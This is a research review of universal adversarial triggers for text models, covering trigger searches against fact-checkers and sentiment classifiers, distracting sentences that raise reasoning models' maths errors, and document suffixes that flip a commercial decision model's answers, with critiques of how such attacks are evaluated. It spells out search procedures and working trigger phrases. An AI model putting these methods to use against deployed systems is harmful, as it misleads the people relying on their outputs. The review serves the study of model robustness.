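The same difficulty arises with fact-checking models, which classify a claim as supported by evidence from Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to decide from it. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, point out that triggers for these models often reverse the claim's meaning by accident, which makes the model's new prediction correct.

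They tried to prevent this inside the search. A second model compares the meaning of the claim with and without the trigger, and the search pays a penalty when the two differ. In outline, it looks for the trigger that minimises

$$\text{loss}\big(l',\, f(t\oplus x)\big) \;+\; \lambda\cdot \text{penalty}\big(x,\; t\oplus x\big)$$

where $l'$ is the wrong label the attacker wants and $\lambda$ sets how much the meaning counts. With $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary trigger search.

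Without the penalty, 8 of the 18 best triggers were negation words. With it, the paper's main text reports only one, but the list in its appendix has two. The penalty also weakened the attack. The fact-checker's F1 score, which combines the share of a class's cases it finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class, fell less than it had without the penalty. Some of the original triggers' strength had therefore come from changing the claim's meaning.

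The penalty is only as reliable as the model that computes it. Similarity models can assign a high score to a sentence and its negation, because the two share nearly all their words. Ribeiro and colleagues had the same problem with their translation score, and their experts rejected many rules that had passed it.

Atanasova and colleagues also had a language model write a complete new claim around each trigger word. These claims read better, but the attacker no longer adds one fixed phrase to a text that someone else wrote.

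Another approach is to leave the search unconstrained and penalize incorrect labels afterwards. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, did this for attacks that rewrite claims. They annotated about 100 claims from each method, without knowing which method had produced them. A claim counted as correct if it was grammatical, had the right label and met the rules of the task. They then multiplied the share of correct claims by the average failure rate of six fact-checking systems, and called the result "potency".

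| Source of the claims | Apparent failure rate | Correct claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.2 | 89.5 | 56.5 |
| Unmodified claims | 44.8 | 97.0 | 43.5 |
| Ribeiro-style rules, made for fact-checking | 57.8 | 62.5 | 36.2 |
| Ribeiro-style rules, made for sentiment | 47.4 | 50.0 | 23.7 |
| Automatic paraphrases with synonyms | 65.6 | 34.0 | 22.3 |

About a third of the automatic paraphrases turn out to be correct when someone reads them. They look like the best attack before the scores are adjusted for this, but afterwards they do worse than the unchanged claims.

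Multiplying the two rates assumes that the systems fail equally often on correct and incorrect claims. This favours the attack, since a system that answers a mislabelled claim sensibly will be marked wrong. If the failure rate is taken as a share of claims, the bounds given earlier are more informative. For the hand-written rules, the systems must have failed on correct claims at least 52.7% of the time. For the paraphrases, the minimum is zero because 66% of the claims were incorrect and the apparent failure rate was 65.6%, so every failure could have been on an incorrect claim. The real figure is certainly higher, as these systems also fail on many ordinary claims.

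### Topic words

An article about football with "abandonware" in front of it is still about football. The plain LSTM of Behjati and colleagues therefore made a mistake when it changed its label for such articles to Sci/Tech. The word is a good sign of a technology story, but the model gave it far too much weight.

Longer triggers are harder to judge. The ten-word version includes "exobiology", "astrobiology", "medulloblastoma" and "tech", which is half the name of the class. News items in this dataset are only a few dozen words long, so ten technical terms make up a sizeable part of the text. A reader would probably still see a list of odd words stuck onto a story about something else, but might hesitate if they had to choose one category for the whole text. The longer triggers add little evidence beyond the short ones, because accuracy had already fallen to its minimum of about 25% with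 three words.

In reading comprehension, it is clearer that the added text doesn't change the correct answer. A reader who sees "where new york may area where they" before a paragraph can still find the answer in the paragraph, because all of its text is still there.

### Triggers found with sentiment words barred

Wallace and colleagues excluded a standard list of sentiment words from their triggers, yet "zoning tapping fiennes" still cut accuracy on positive reviews by 57 points. Arockiaraj and colleagues found that "bad bad bad" cut their model's accuracy on positive reviews by 53 points. The two teams trained separate models, so the comparison is rough, but a model that reacts as strongly to "zoning tapping fiennes" as to "bad bad bad" does not use evidence the way a reader would.

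The words in a trigger can carry information without changing the correct answer. Fiennes is an actor's surname, and Blutarsky, from the trigger "comedy comedy blutarsky", is a character in a well-known comedy. After setting aside very common words, Arockiaraj and colleagues found that "comedy" was among the three most frequent words in positive training reviews. A model could therefore reasonably learn that "comedy" goes slightly with praise. But it is still wrong to label a scathing review positive because someone has written "comedy" twice in front of it, since the review itself is no more favourable.

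Lists of barred words also miss some words of praise. Song and colleagues reran the Wallace search with the same list, and the best three-word trigger for getting negative reviews classified as positive was "vividly riveting soar", in which "riveting" is praise for a film. That trigger cut accuracy to 9.1%, and an eight-word trigger beginning "sunny vitality blessed" cut it to 2.9%. Accuracy with "comedy comedy blutarsky" was 23.6%, and some of the difference may well be due to praise that the list didn't cover.

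### Natural-sounding triggers

Song and colleagues designed their own method to produce triggers that people wouldn't notice. It uses a text autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a list of numbers (a code) and then rebuilds the sentence from it. A second network, the generator, learns to turn random noise into codes that resemble those of real sentences. The autoencoder's decoder turns these codes into new phrases, so the method can search for triggers by adjusting the noise.

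1. Draw a random noise vector $n_0$ and decode it into a phrase.
2. Put the phrase in front of a batch of reviews and compute the classifier's loss.
3. Move the noise vector a step in the direction that raises the loss. The decoder outputs separate words, which block gradients, so the researchers used a sampling trick that lets an approximate gradient through.
4. If the vector is now more than 10 units from $n_0$, pull it back to that distance. Further out, the decoder tends to write nonsense.
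5. Repeat for 1,000 steps, and run the whole procedure from 256 starting points.

This avoids the rounding problem of the embedding attacks, because the decoder turns every noise vector into actual words. To choose among the 256 candidates, the researchers took the one with the lowest value of

$$m_1 + 0.05\,m_2$$

where $m_1$ is the classifier's accuracy with the trigger and $m_2$ is GPT-2's average loss per token, which is low for predictable text. For eight-word triggers on negative reviews, the chosen phrase left 8.55% accuracy with a GPT-2 loss of 6.65, for a score of 0.418. The phrase chosen on accuracy alone left 7.68% with a loss of 8.88, which scores 0.521. Giving up less than one point of accuracy bought a much more ordinary phrase.

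The table compares the two methods by their effect on the same LSTM's accuracy, in per cent. Without a trigger, the LSTM's accuracy was 89.0% on positive reviews and 82.6% on negative ones.

| Reviews | Natural trigger | Accuracy | Wallace search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | but neither the | 43.0 | drown soggy timeout | 18.9 |
| Positive | a flat explosion empty over | 25.9 | drown soggy mixes soggy timeout | 10.7 |
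| Negative | combined energy efficiency | 20.0 | vividly riveting soar | 9.1 |
| Negative | they can deeply restore our | 17.1 | captures stamina lifetime without prevents | 5.3 |

"Combined energy efficiency" is probably the most convincing published sentiment trigger. It expresses no opinion of a film, yet it changed at least 62% of the predicted labels on negative reviews. Not every harmless phrase has this effect, since the most effective of 256 random three-word phrases from the same generator left accuracy at 66.8%. "A flat explosion empty over" is more doubtful because "flat" and "empty" are common complaints about films.

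To assess automatic detection, the researchers measured the triggers' oddness in three ways. The first was word frequency, which makes the older triggers easy to spot. The words in "zoning tapping fiennes" appear an average of 14 times each in the training data, against 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews. The second was GPT-2's loss, which was even lower for the natural inference triggers than for the original text. The third was a pair of online grammar checkers, which found modestly fewer errors in the natural sentiment triggers (12.5 and 21.9 per 100 words) than in the older ones (15.6 and 28.1). The paper doesn't report what share of attacked texts a detector would flag while leaving ordinary reviews alone.

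Two studies used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. In one, workers saw a new, natural trigger and an older one and chose the more natural. They picked the new one 78% of the time when they saw the triggers alone and 61% of the time when the triggers were attached to texts. In the other, which produced the naturalness ratings given earlier, workers saw a single text and said whether it was naturally generated. Each item got five judgements.

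Participants in the two studies were not asked whether the review was positive or negative, or whether the hypothesis followed from the premise. The results can therefore show whether people would notice the trigger, but not whether they would still give the original answer. A less noticeable trigger can even be more likely to change that answer, because a reader can skip over gibberish as a glitch, whereas a fluent phrase looks like part of the review and so counts towards its meaning. For example, "But neither the" sounds natural partly because it sounds like the start of a complaint.

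### What people say when asked for the label

Attacks that replace words in individual texts can change the label people give those texts. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults read altered and unaltered texts, and gave the original sentiment label to 88.8% of the unaltered ones and 71.9% of the altered ones. For five of the nine attacks, people would have given the wrong label to more than a quarter of the texts.

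Careful human writers don't do much better. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people edited film reviews to fool a classifier, under strict instructions to keep the meaning. They succeeded about half the time. Independent annotators judged that only 58% of the successful edits kept their original sentiment, so the classifier was actually wrong in roughly 29% of attempts.

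These figures don't carry over directly to triggers, which leave every original word in place. Adding a phrase might be less likely to change the correct label than replacing a word, or more likely if the phrase is as strongly worded as "irredeemably disgusting garbage". But the figures do show that intending to preserve the label and using automatic filters don't reliably preserve it.

Some researchers now use a language model as the judge. *LBA* (2026) reports that GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of original film reviews correctly, but its corresponding rate on altered reviews was 60.6% to 66.2%, depending on the attack. This method is cheap and useful for comparing attacks, but it can't settle whether the correct label changed, because the alteration may also cause GPT-4o to make mistakes.

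### The controls a fair claim needs

Four controls would separate a fooled model from one that has read the added words correctly.

- **Human relabelling with the phrase in place.** People should label the text exactly as the model receives it, without knowing that anyone has altered it, and should also label untouched texts, since readers disagree with about one in nine of those anyway. *TCAB* (2022) offers a workable procedure from a large collection of attacks. Five workers rated each of 5,581 altered texts from 1 to 5, and the label counted as preserved only if the median was on the original side of 3. For triggers, the texts that matter most are those on which the model changed its answer.
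- **A barred-word list.** It should cover the class names, their synonyms and, for inference and fact-checking, negation. Someone should read the winning triggers as well, because "riveting" slipped past a standard list.
- **A neutral phrase of the same length.** This measures the effect of having any extra words at the front. It has to be chosen in advance. The best of 256 random phrases is already the product of a search.
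- **A phrase that openly names the class**, such as "bad bad bad" or "this is a technology story". It shows how far the model moves on honest evidence. If a trigger with no such content moves the model as far or further, the model's response is out of proportion to what the words mean.

No study of sentiment or news triggers discussed here used all four.

| Study | Barred list | Neutral or random phrase, not selected for effect | Phrase that names the class | Human relabelling |
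|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behjati and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Wallace and colleagues, sentiment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Song and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No, naturalness only |
| Arockiaraj and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |

In their work on a commercial decision model, Liu and colleagues used a neutral note and banned words that name each question's subject. They argue that the ban keeps the correct answer fixed "by construction", but this is an assumption that a few hundred human labels could test.

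## How many inputs, tasks and models one text can fool

The 2017 image paper called a pattern universal if it worked on most photographs, for one network doing one task. Papers on text also use the word for a phrase that works on several tasks or on several models. These are separate claims, and a phrase can meet one and fail the others. Write $f(x,q)$ for the answer that model $f$ gives to question $q$ about text $x$, and $t\oplus x$ for $x$ with the fixed text $t$ attached at either end. The fooling rate is then

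$$F(t;\,f,q) = \Pr_x\big(f(t\oplus x,\,q)\neq f(x,\,q)\big)$$

Suppose someone finds $t$ by working with model $f_0$ and question $q_0$.

- $t$ is universal across inputs if $F(t; f_0, q_0)$ is high on held-out texts.
- It is universal across tasks if $F(t; f_0, q)$ is also high for other questions $q$.
- It is universal across models if $F(t; f, q_0)$ is also high for other models $f$.

The classifiers of 2019 each did one job, so early work on how widely a trigger succeeds produced a lot of evidence about inputs, some about models and almost none about tasks. A single language model will answer any question, so researchers can now test one trigger on many tasks. The newest evidence on triggers that cause wrong answers comes from two studies, one on mathematics problems and one on sorting documents.

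### Irrelevant sentences after mathematics problems

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that make a reasoning model fail at mathematics when added to the end of any problem. They settled on three: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175. The abstract reports that these sentences increase the likelihood of a wrong answer by more than 300%.

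Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so the team did most of its searching on a weaker model, DeepSeek V3.

1. They took 2,000 problems and dropped the 382 that V3 got wrong, which left 1,618.
2. GPT-4o added words before or after each problem, revising them after every failure, for up to 20 attempts. Another model checked V3's answers. V3 eventually gave a wrong answer to 574 of the problems, or 35%.
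3. They gave those 574 altered problems to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same family. R1 got 114 of them wrong, or 20%.
4. People read the altered problems and solved them. About 60% still meant the same as the original, and in about 80% of those, R1's answer really was wrong.
5. From what remained, the team picked the three endings that did not depend on the particular problem.

If the percentages from the human check apply to all 114 problems, R1 made real errors on only about 55 of them, or 3% of the 1,618, even though GPT-4o had tailored the added words to each problem.

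The 35% for V3 is also less impressive than it looks, because it counts any failure in twenty attempts at a problem. If V3 failed at random on 2.2% of attempts, regardless of what GPT-4o added, it would fail at least once on about 36% of the problems. But the additions probably had some effect, since R1 then failed on a fifth of the altered problems, compared with its ordinary error rate of 1.5% in the later test.

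For that test, Rajeev and colleagues drew 225 problems from nine sources, added each sentence in turn without adapting it, and ran each model several times per problem. They tested R1 and a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. The paper reports error rates as multiples of each model's ordinary rate. The table converts these to percentages, assuming that the paper numbers its sentences in the same order throughout.

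| Sentence added | R1, multiple | R1, errors | Smaller model, multiple | Smaller model, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.5% | 1.0 | 2.8% |
| Advice on saving | 1.7 | 2.6% | 1.94 | 5.5% |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 | 1.5% | 1.24 | 3.5% |
| Suggested number | 2.0 | 3.0% | 1.24 | 3.5% |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 4.5% | 2.83 | 8.0% |

The "300%" comes from the last row, where R1's error rate rises from 1.5% to 4.5%. That is three times the original rate, or an increase of 200%. Out of 225 problems, R1 gets about ten wrong instead of about three. It still solves more than 95% of the problems with any one of the three sentences added.

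The last row also counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences produces an error, so the model gets three chances to go wrong. Without any added sentence, three independent tries at a 1.5% error rate would produce at least one error on

$$1-(1-0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

of problems. For the smaller model the same calculation gives 8.2%, slightly more than the 8.0% observed. Real repeated tries would produce somewhat fewer failures than this, since a model tends to fail on the same hard problems again. So the sentences may well do something, but the fair comparison is with three tries on the unaltered problem, and the paper doesn't report it.

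The figures for single sentences don't have this problem. The most effective sentence, the one suggesting a number, doubled R1's error rate, adding three or four wrong answers among the 225. The fact about cats, which gave the paper its title, had no measurable effect on R1 and a small effect on the other model, though the abstract says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

### Whether the added sentence is really irrelevant

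The advice on saving can change the correct answer to a problem about money. In one of the paper's examples, Kim spends 25,000 dollars to open a store, pays expenses of 1,500 dollars a month, and recovers the cost in ten months, so her monthly revenue is 4,000 dollars. With the advice added, the model answered 4,625. That is correct if Kim saves a fifth of her profit, because she then needs a profit of 3,125 dollars a month to have 2,500 left for the cost of the store. The model seems to have read the advice as a condition of the problem, which is not unreasonable.

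In other cases the error is plain because the added text is irrelevant to the problem. Adding the cat fact to a question about the chance of getting at least ten heads in twelve coin flips, when the first two are heads, changed the answer from the correct 7/128 to 7/32. R1 also got a calculus problem wrong after the advice on saving.

The suggested number also differs because it is a hint. Given the problem alone, R1 wrote 2,346 tokens and correctly found that the side of a triangle was 61. When the question about 175 followed the problem, R1 wrote 16,420 tokens and settled on 175, partly on the grounds that the problem suggested it. A student might defer to a teacher's hint in the same way.

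In the paper's other example of this hint, the answer appears to change from wrong to right. The problem asks for Bob's weight, given that Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds and that subtracting three times Jim's weight from Bob's leaves a quarter of Bob's weight. The paper lists the answer as changing from 171.43 to 160, but 160 is correct. Either the two numbers are in the wrong order or the model's answer became correct when the hint was added. A fooling rate would count a change from wrong to right, but an error rate should not.

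With a trigger, 16.2% of R1's responses were more than twice their original length, as were 32.5% of the smaller model's, 9.9% of those from OpenAI's o1 and 6.0% of those from o3-mini. The length of a reasoning model's responses can vary a lot between runs, so some of these increases would have happened without a trigger. The paper has no comparable figures for repeated runs on the same unaltered problem.

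A later, larger version was presented at a 2025 conference. It added the sentences to 1,000 school mathematics problems and found some models up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly, according to *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a news post by the machine-learning tools company Weights & Biases. That figure means little without the starting error rate, since a rise from 0.5% to 4% is also a 700% increase. Telling the models to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors. Training them on known triggers did not protect them against new ones.

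### Newer work on distracting text

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this test on the leading models of 2026. Several recent papers study distracting text in mathematics problems, but they mostly use older or smaller models, and they don't use one fixed sentence as the distractor.

Distractors often do more damage when they are closely related to the problem. In *DAGGER* (2026), distractors lowered reasoning models' accuracy by 14.2 to 19.9 points. The most disruptive kind gave a quantity for another person or thing connected with the problem, which the models confused with the quantity they needed. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) compares distractors that resemble the relevant material with ones that don't. On mathematics, accuracy was 79.7% with similar distractors and 87.8% with dissimilar ones. On analogies, it was 21.0% with similar distractors and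 52.3% with dissimilar ones, though on a third task it was slightly higher with the similar ones. This makes a universal sentence harder to find, because no single sentence can resemble every problem.

The same paper tests five small open models on mathematics problems with varying numbers of distractors. Going from one to ten changed the accuracy of four models by at most 3.5 points, sometimes for the better. Llama 3.1, the weakest of the five, lost 9.5 points. With 50 distractors, the losses ranged from 1.5 points for the largest Qwen model to 30.5 for Llama. If ten irrelevant statements barely affect most of these models, a single remark about cats is unlikely to affect them much.

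Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, report that one irrelevant clause can still make accuracy on school word problems collapse. They divide the model's computation into four stages: recognising the kind of problem, choosing the operations, filling in the numbers and calculating. They trace the failure to the choice of operations and to a particular set of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry out self-attention. The Kim's store example fits this pattern, since the model did the arithmetic correctly but added an unnecessary step. A clause that seems to call for a calculation might therefore do more harm than plain trivia, which is roughly what the R1 figures show.

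### One suffix for many documents

The strongest recent case for a universal phrase comes from Liu and colleagues' work on Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. Jev is a typed decision model. It takes a document and a developer's question with fixed answer options, such as whether a news story is about sports, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The question and the document are sent in separate fields, and the researchers changed only the document, by adding a short suffix.

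They looked for a separate suffix for each of nine datasets, using a few documents from each and only the probabilities that Jev returned. They then added each finished suffix, unchanged, to held-out documents. The correct answer for each document was "yes", and Jev had given "yes" a probability of at least 80% without the suffix. They counted a success when the answer changed to "no".

To keep the correct answer to the sports question fixed, Liu and colleagues barred words such as "sport", "team", "league" and "coach" from the suffix. They reasoned that a story counts as being about sports because of what it contains. A suffix without sports words adds no sports content, and it removes none because every original word stays in place. This doesn't work for opinions, where almost any added remark may change the overall tone, so they left film reviews out of their totals.

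| Documents | Question | Average length in tokens | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions (TREC) | Does it ask about a person or people? | 15 | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| News (AG News) | Is it about sports? | 50 | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | Is it about a company or business? | 66 | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Yahoo! Answers | Is it about sports? | 86 | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| Patent abstracts | Is it about chemistry or metallurgy? | 109 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
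| Abstracts of research papers | Is it about computer science? | 261 | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Online discussions (20 Newsgroups) | Is it mainly about space or astronomy? | 283 | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| European human rights cases | Does it concern torture or degrading treatment? | 2,163 | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| Full research papers | Is it about computer science? | 2,831 | 15 of 30 (50%) |

In total, the suffixes flipped 114 of 264 documents, or 43%. Neither a neutral note nor the same suffixes with their words shuffled flipped any, so the effect depends on the particular words and their order. Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers queried each document ten times and took the majority answer. When they repeated the whole test, the suffixes flipped 122 documents, or 46%.

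Document length made surprisingly little difference. A suffix is about 0.5% of a full research paper and still flipped half of the papers. Flips on short texts are more doubtful, because the suffix can be nearly as long as the text. The TREC documents are questions, and their suffix was also worded like a question, so a reader asked what the text is asking about could reasonably be unsure which question to consider. Without TREC, the total is 97 of 234, or 41%, so the overall result doesn't depend on it.

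### How far the 43% generalises

The published 95% confidence interval, 37% to 49%, was calculated as if the 264 documents were independent, but they come from nine datasets, each tested with its own suffix, with rates from 10% to 67%. Treating each dataset as one observation still gives an average of 43%, but the interval widens to roughly 27% to 60%. This wider interval is the better guide to what a new search on a new dataset would yield. The rates for single datasets are also very uncertain. For example, three flips out of 30 are compatible with a true rate from 2% to 27%.

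There was also only one universal search per dataset, so nobody knows how much the result depends on luck in the search. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026), which looks for suffixes that make language models follow a supplied passage, also ran its universal searches only once, though it repeated its searches for suffixes tailored to one item.

The 43% covers only errors from "yes" to "no". The suffixes push Jev towards "no", so they would presumably not change answers that were already "no". On a collection with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, the fooling rate would then be about 22%. The 43% also covers only confident answers. Answers on which Jev was unsure would probably be easier to flip, so including them would raise the rate.

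### One suffix on other questions

Liu and colleagues then added each suffix, without further search, to 20 held-out documents from each of the other eight datasets, giving 72 pairs of a suffix and a new dataset. Each dataset has its own question and documents, so this changes both the task and the data.

The average share of documents flipped was 18%. It was at least 50% in 11 pairs and below 20% in 51. One suffix, found on full research papers, raised the average considerably. It flipped between 90% and 100% of the documents in five other datasets (news, encyclopedia entries, patent abstracts, paper abstracts and online discussions) and 45% of the human rights cases. Without those six pairs, the average over the remaining 66 is about 12%.

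Most of the nine suffixes are weak across tasks, but one is remarkably strong. Chance doesn't explain its 18 or more flips out of 20 on each of five datasets, since a neutral note gets none. However, the researchers could only identify it as the best after seeing these results, so a fair estimate of its strength would need further datasets that weren't used to select it.

Oddly, this suffix did better on documents from other datasets than on those from its own, where it flipped 50%. It flipped at least 90% of the news stories, whereas the suffix searched for on news flipped 10%. The low rate for news is therefore weak evidence of how well Jev resists attack on news stories, because a good suffix existed and the search failed to find it. The same is true of research paper abstracts, the other dataset with a rate of 10%. The 43% average thus partly measures how well the search worked, and the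 best possible suffix for each dataset could be much more effective.

This is the clearest evidence so far that one text can be universal across tasks. Xu and colleagues' 2022 triggers also worked across tasks, but finding them required access to the model's internals.

### Suffixes that mention the answer options

A sceptic could object that these suffixes have meaning. They contain none of the barred subject words, but eight of the nine contain a word for the negative answer, and most are about the question or the classification in some way. If a document ends with a remark about whether the right answer is "no", the model might simply be relying on that remark. The change in its answer would then be closer to persuasion than to the effect of a faint pattern on a photograph.

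Several of the tests are evidence against the idea that the suffixes work by persuading Jev. Openly asking Jev for the wrong answer flipped none of the 264 documents. Deleting the negative word in a suffix or replacing it with its opposite removed nearly all the flips, but the word was useless by itself. When the developer's question warned Jev not to follow instructions inside the document, the suffixes flipped 155 documents overall, compared with 122 without the warning in the same round of tests. If Jev had been obeying the suffixes as instructions, the warning should have made them weaker. Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to words that the warning happens to share with some of the suffixes.

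The suffixes' effect depended on the form of the question. Each request asked Jev both to judge whether a statement was true and to choose between named options. On five of the nine datasets, Jev's multiple-choice answers stayed correct for all 150 documents, including those whose true-or-false answer had flipped. Across all nine datasets, about 13% of the multiple-choice answers flipped. Jev could evidently still tell what most of the documents were about, which is decent evidence that the suffixes did not change their subject. This result also makes the attack much less universal, since rewording the question as a choice defeated it on those five datasets. A new search aimed at the multiple-choice form found other suffixes, which flipped the answers for 22 of 60 documents.

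The objection still has some force, because the suffixes need a word from the model's own answer options and an image perturbation needs nothing comparable. Like the "bad bad bad" control for sentiment, the suffixes mention the answer the attacker wants, though they give no reason for it. A reader who understood the question would almost certainly ignore such a suffix on a patent or a court case, but no one has tested this on human readers.

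### From one model to another

Neither study shows that one text is universal across models. Liu and colleagues tested their suffixes only on Jev, the only closed commercial model of its type at the time. Rajeev and colleagues found their sentences on one model and tested them on two others, but all three are related. R1 and V3 come from the same developer and family, and the third model was trained on R1's outputs. The rise in errors was also small, so there was little effect to transfer.

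*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) tested 13 open models and found that phrases tuned to get past one chat model's safety training also transfer inconsistently to others. The best result for causing wrong answers is still the word "nobody", from 2019, though adding it may change the correct answer. But the three models it fooled were all trained on the same data.

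Transfer between models may matter less to an attacker than it did in 2017, because many applications can now rely on one commercial model and differ only in the questions they send it. Someone who finds a phrase that fools the model in one application could then try it on the others without needing it to work on a second model.

### The text results beside the image result

The shares in this table have different denominators. The image rate counts any change of label on any photograph, the mathematics figure is an error rate over all problems, and the Jev figure counts only confident, correct "yes" answers that became "no".

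| | Image pattern, 2017 | Sentences after mathematics problems, 2025 | Suffixes on Jev, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share fooled on held-out inputs | 78% to 94% of photographs, depending on the network | R1's errors rise from 1.5% to at most 3.0% with one sentence, and to 4.5% if any of three may succeed | 43% on average, from 10% to 67% by dataset |
| Is the original answer still correct? | Yes, judging by example pictures | Usually, but the advice on saving can alter problems about money | Probably, under the barred-word rule, with no check by readers |
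| Visibility | Faint or invisible | An ordinary sentence, plainly off the subject | Obvious to anyone who reads the end of the document |
| Transfer to other tasks | Not tested in 2017, but shown for later image perturbations | Not tested beyond mathematics | 18% on average over 72 pairs, and 90% to 100% on five datasets for the best suffix |
| Transfer to other models | 52% on average, between networks trained on the same photographs | Found on V3, with a small effect on two related models | Not tested |

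## Whether text classifiers share the geometry behind the image result

A phrase that fools a text model may or may not work for the same reason as a pattern that fools an image model. The usual explanation for images is geometric. The decision boundary lies in similar directions from many photographs, so the same perturbation moves many of them across it. The main rival explanation for text is that certain words often appear with certain labels in the training data, and the model gives those words too much weight.

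### Why one vector can work on many images

Let $r(x)$ be the shortest vector that carries photograph $x$ over the decision boundary. It is perpendicular to the boundary, so it gives the boundary's orientation near $x$. If these directions were unrelated from one photograph to the next, a vector that changed the classification of one would have little effect on the others. The best universal vector would have to be about as long as random noise with the same effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that length at roughly 20,000 for most ImageNet photographs, ten times their cap of 2,000.

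To change a classifier's label for a photograph $x$, random noise has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as $r(x)$, the shortest perturbation that changes it, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For these photographs $\sqrt{d}$ is about 390 and the noise has to be about 20,000 long, so $r(x)$ is only about 50 long. A universal vector of length 2,000 is therefore about 40 times as long as a perturbation made for one photograph, but a tenth as long as noise with the same effect.

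To see how closely the directions are related, the researchers computed $r(x)$ for validation images on the network CaffeNet, scaled each to length 1, and made them the columns of a matrix. They looked at the matrix's singular values, which show how the columns are spread out. The first singular value is large when many columns lie close to one line. Each later value measures how much lies along the next best line perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

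Suppose there are four images with only two pixel values each.

| Shortest paths, scaled to length 1 | First singular value | Second singular value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (−1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0), (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) | 1.81 | 0.85 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

In these examples, the first singular value is the square root of the sum of the squared first coordinates. For the second row, it is $\sqrt{1+1+0.64+0.64} = 1.81$. The squares of the two singular values always add up to 4, the number of images, so the relevant measure is how unevenly they divide that total.

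If each image is at distance 1 from a flat boundary, a push in the direction of (1.25, 0) and slightly longer than it moves all four images in the second row across their boundaries. No single push can move more than two of the images in the third row across theirs.

The first row is what a linear classifier with two classes produces. Such a classifier multiplies each input number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Its boundary is flat, and every shortest path runs along the list of weights, $W$. A lemma in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives the path exactly:

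$$r(x) = -\frac{W^{\top}x+\alpha}{\|W\|^2}\,W$$

where $-\alpha$ is the threshold. Only the fraction depends on $x$, so there is one non-zero singular value however many images one collects.

But singular values ignore sign, which matters in the first row. Images on opposite sides of the boundary need opposite pushes, so a single vector can move only two of the four across it. A follow-up paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), makes the same point about any linear classifier with two balanced classes. One direction is enough to change the classification of every input if the attacker can choose the sign for each, but a single vector changes only half.

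On CaffeNet, the singular values fell quickly, whereas those of random directions fell slowly. A random vector of length 2,000 drawn from the span of the top 100 singular vectors (all their linear combinations) fooled nearly 38% of images not used in the calculation, compared with about 10% for an unrestricted random vector and 85% for the optimised one. So 100 directions out of about 150,000 account for much of the effect, and the optimisation gets the rest by choosing a good vector within their span.

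### Flat and curved boundaries

The follow-up paper also proves that if the boundary is flat near each image and the shortest paths to it nearly fit into $m$ dimensions, a universal perturbation exists whose length grows with $\sqrt{m}$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$. For a linear classifier with $L$ classes, $m$ is at most $L-1$. Deep networks need a larger $m$, and the resulting bound is too loose to explain why such small vectors fool them. The result also has the sign problem, since it guarantees only that either $v$ or $-v$ will work on each image.

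Curvature helps with both difficulties. Moving parallel to a flat boundary never reaches it, but if the boundary curves towards the image, moving sideways in either direction does. The paper proves that when the boundaries near most images curve this way along the same set of directions, a small vector drawn at random from that set fools the classifier on most images. It also reports that deep image networks have such directions.

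In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined 100 small photographs and found up to 50 perpendicular directions around each in which the boundary stayed close. At every boundary point they measured, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away in others, and on networks with ordinary training it tended to bend away on average. This complicates the 2017 theory a little but is compatible with it, because the theory requires only some shared directions in which the boundary bends towards the image. The team worked outwards from one image at a time, so the results don't show whether different images share their directions. Training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than architecture did, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a text model has the same geometry as an image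 model.

### The same test for text

The matrix needs columns of equal length, but texts differ in length. One solution is to insert a placeholder of, say, three tokens into every text, find the smallest change to the placeholder's embeddings that changes the model's answer, and use that change as the text's column. In the standard version of BERT, an embedding has 768 numbers, so each column would have 2,304. If the singular values fell quickly, different texts would share directions in which the model is easy to fool. An attacker would still need real tokens whose embeddings lie in those directions.

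No published study seems to have measured this geometry for a text classifier, including the large language models of 2025 and 2026. A single vector fools BERT when added to every embedding, which suggests that some shared direction exists, but Gao and Oates left the explanation to future work. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) proposes a way to approximate a large language model's decision boundary, which could make the measurement more practical.

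In the closest test on text, *Subspace Defense* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) altered sentences from film reviews to fool a classifier and recorded how each alteration changed the model's final internal summary of the sentence. The singular values of these changes fell quickly, but because the changes were measured at the end of the network, this is weak evidence of shared directions in the input. The last step of such a model is a linear classifier, so in a two-class task every successful alteration has to move the summary across the same flat boundary, however much the alterations differ in the input.

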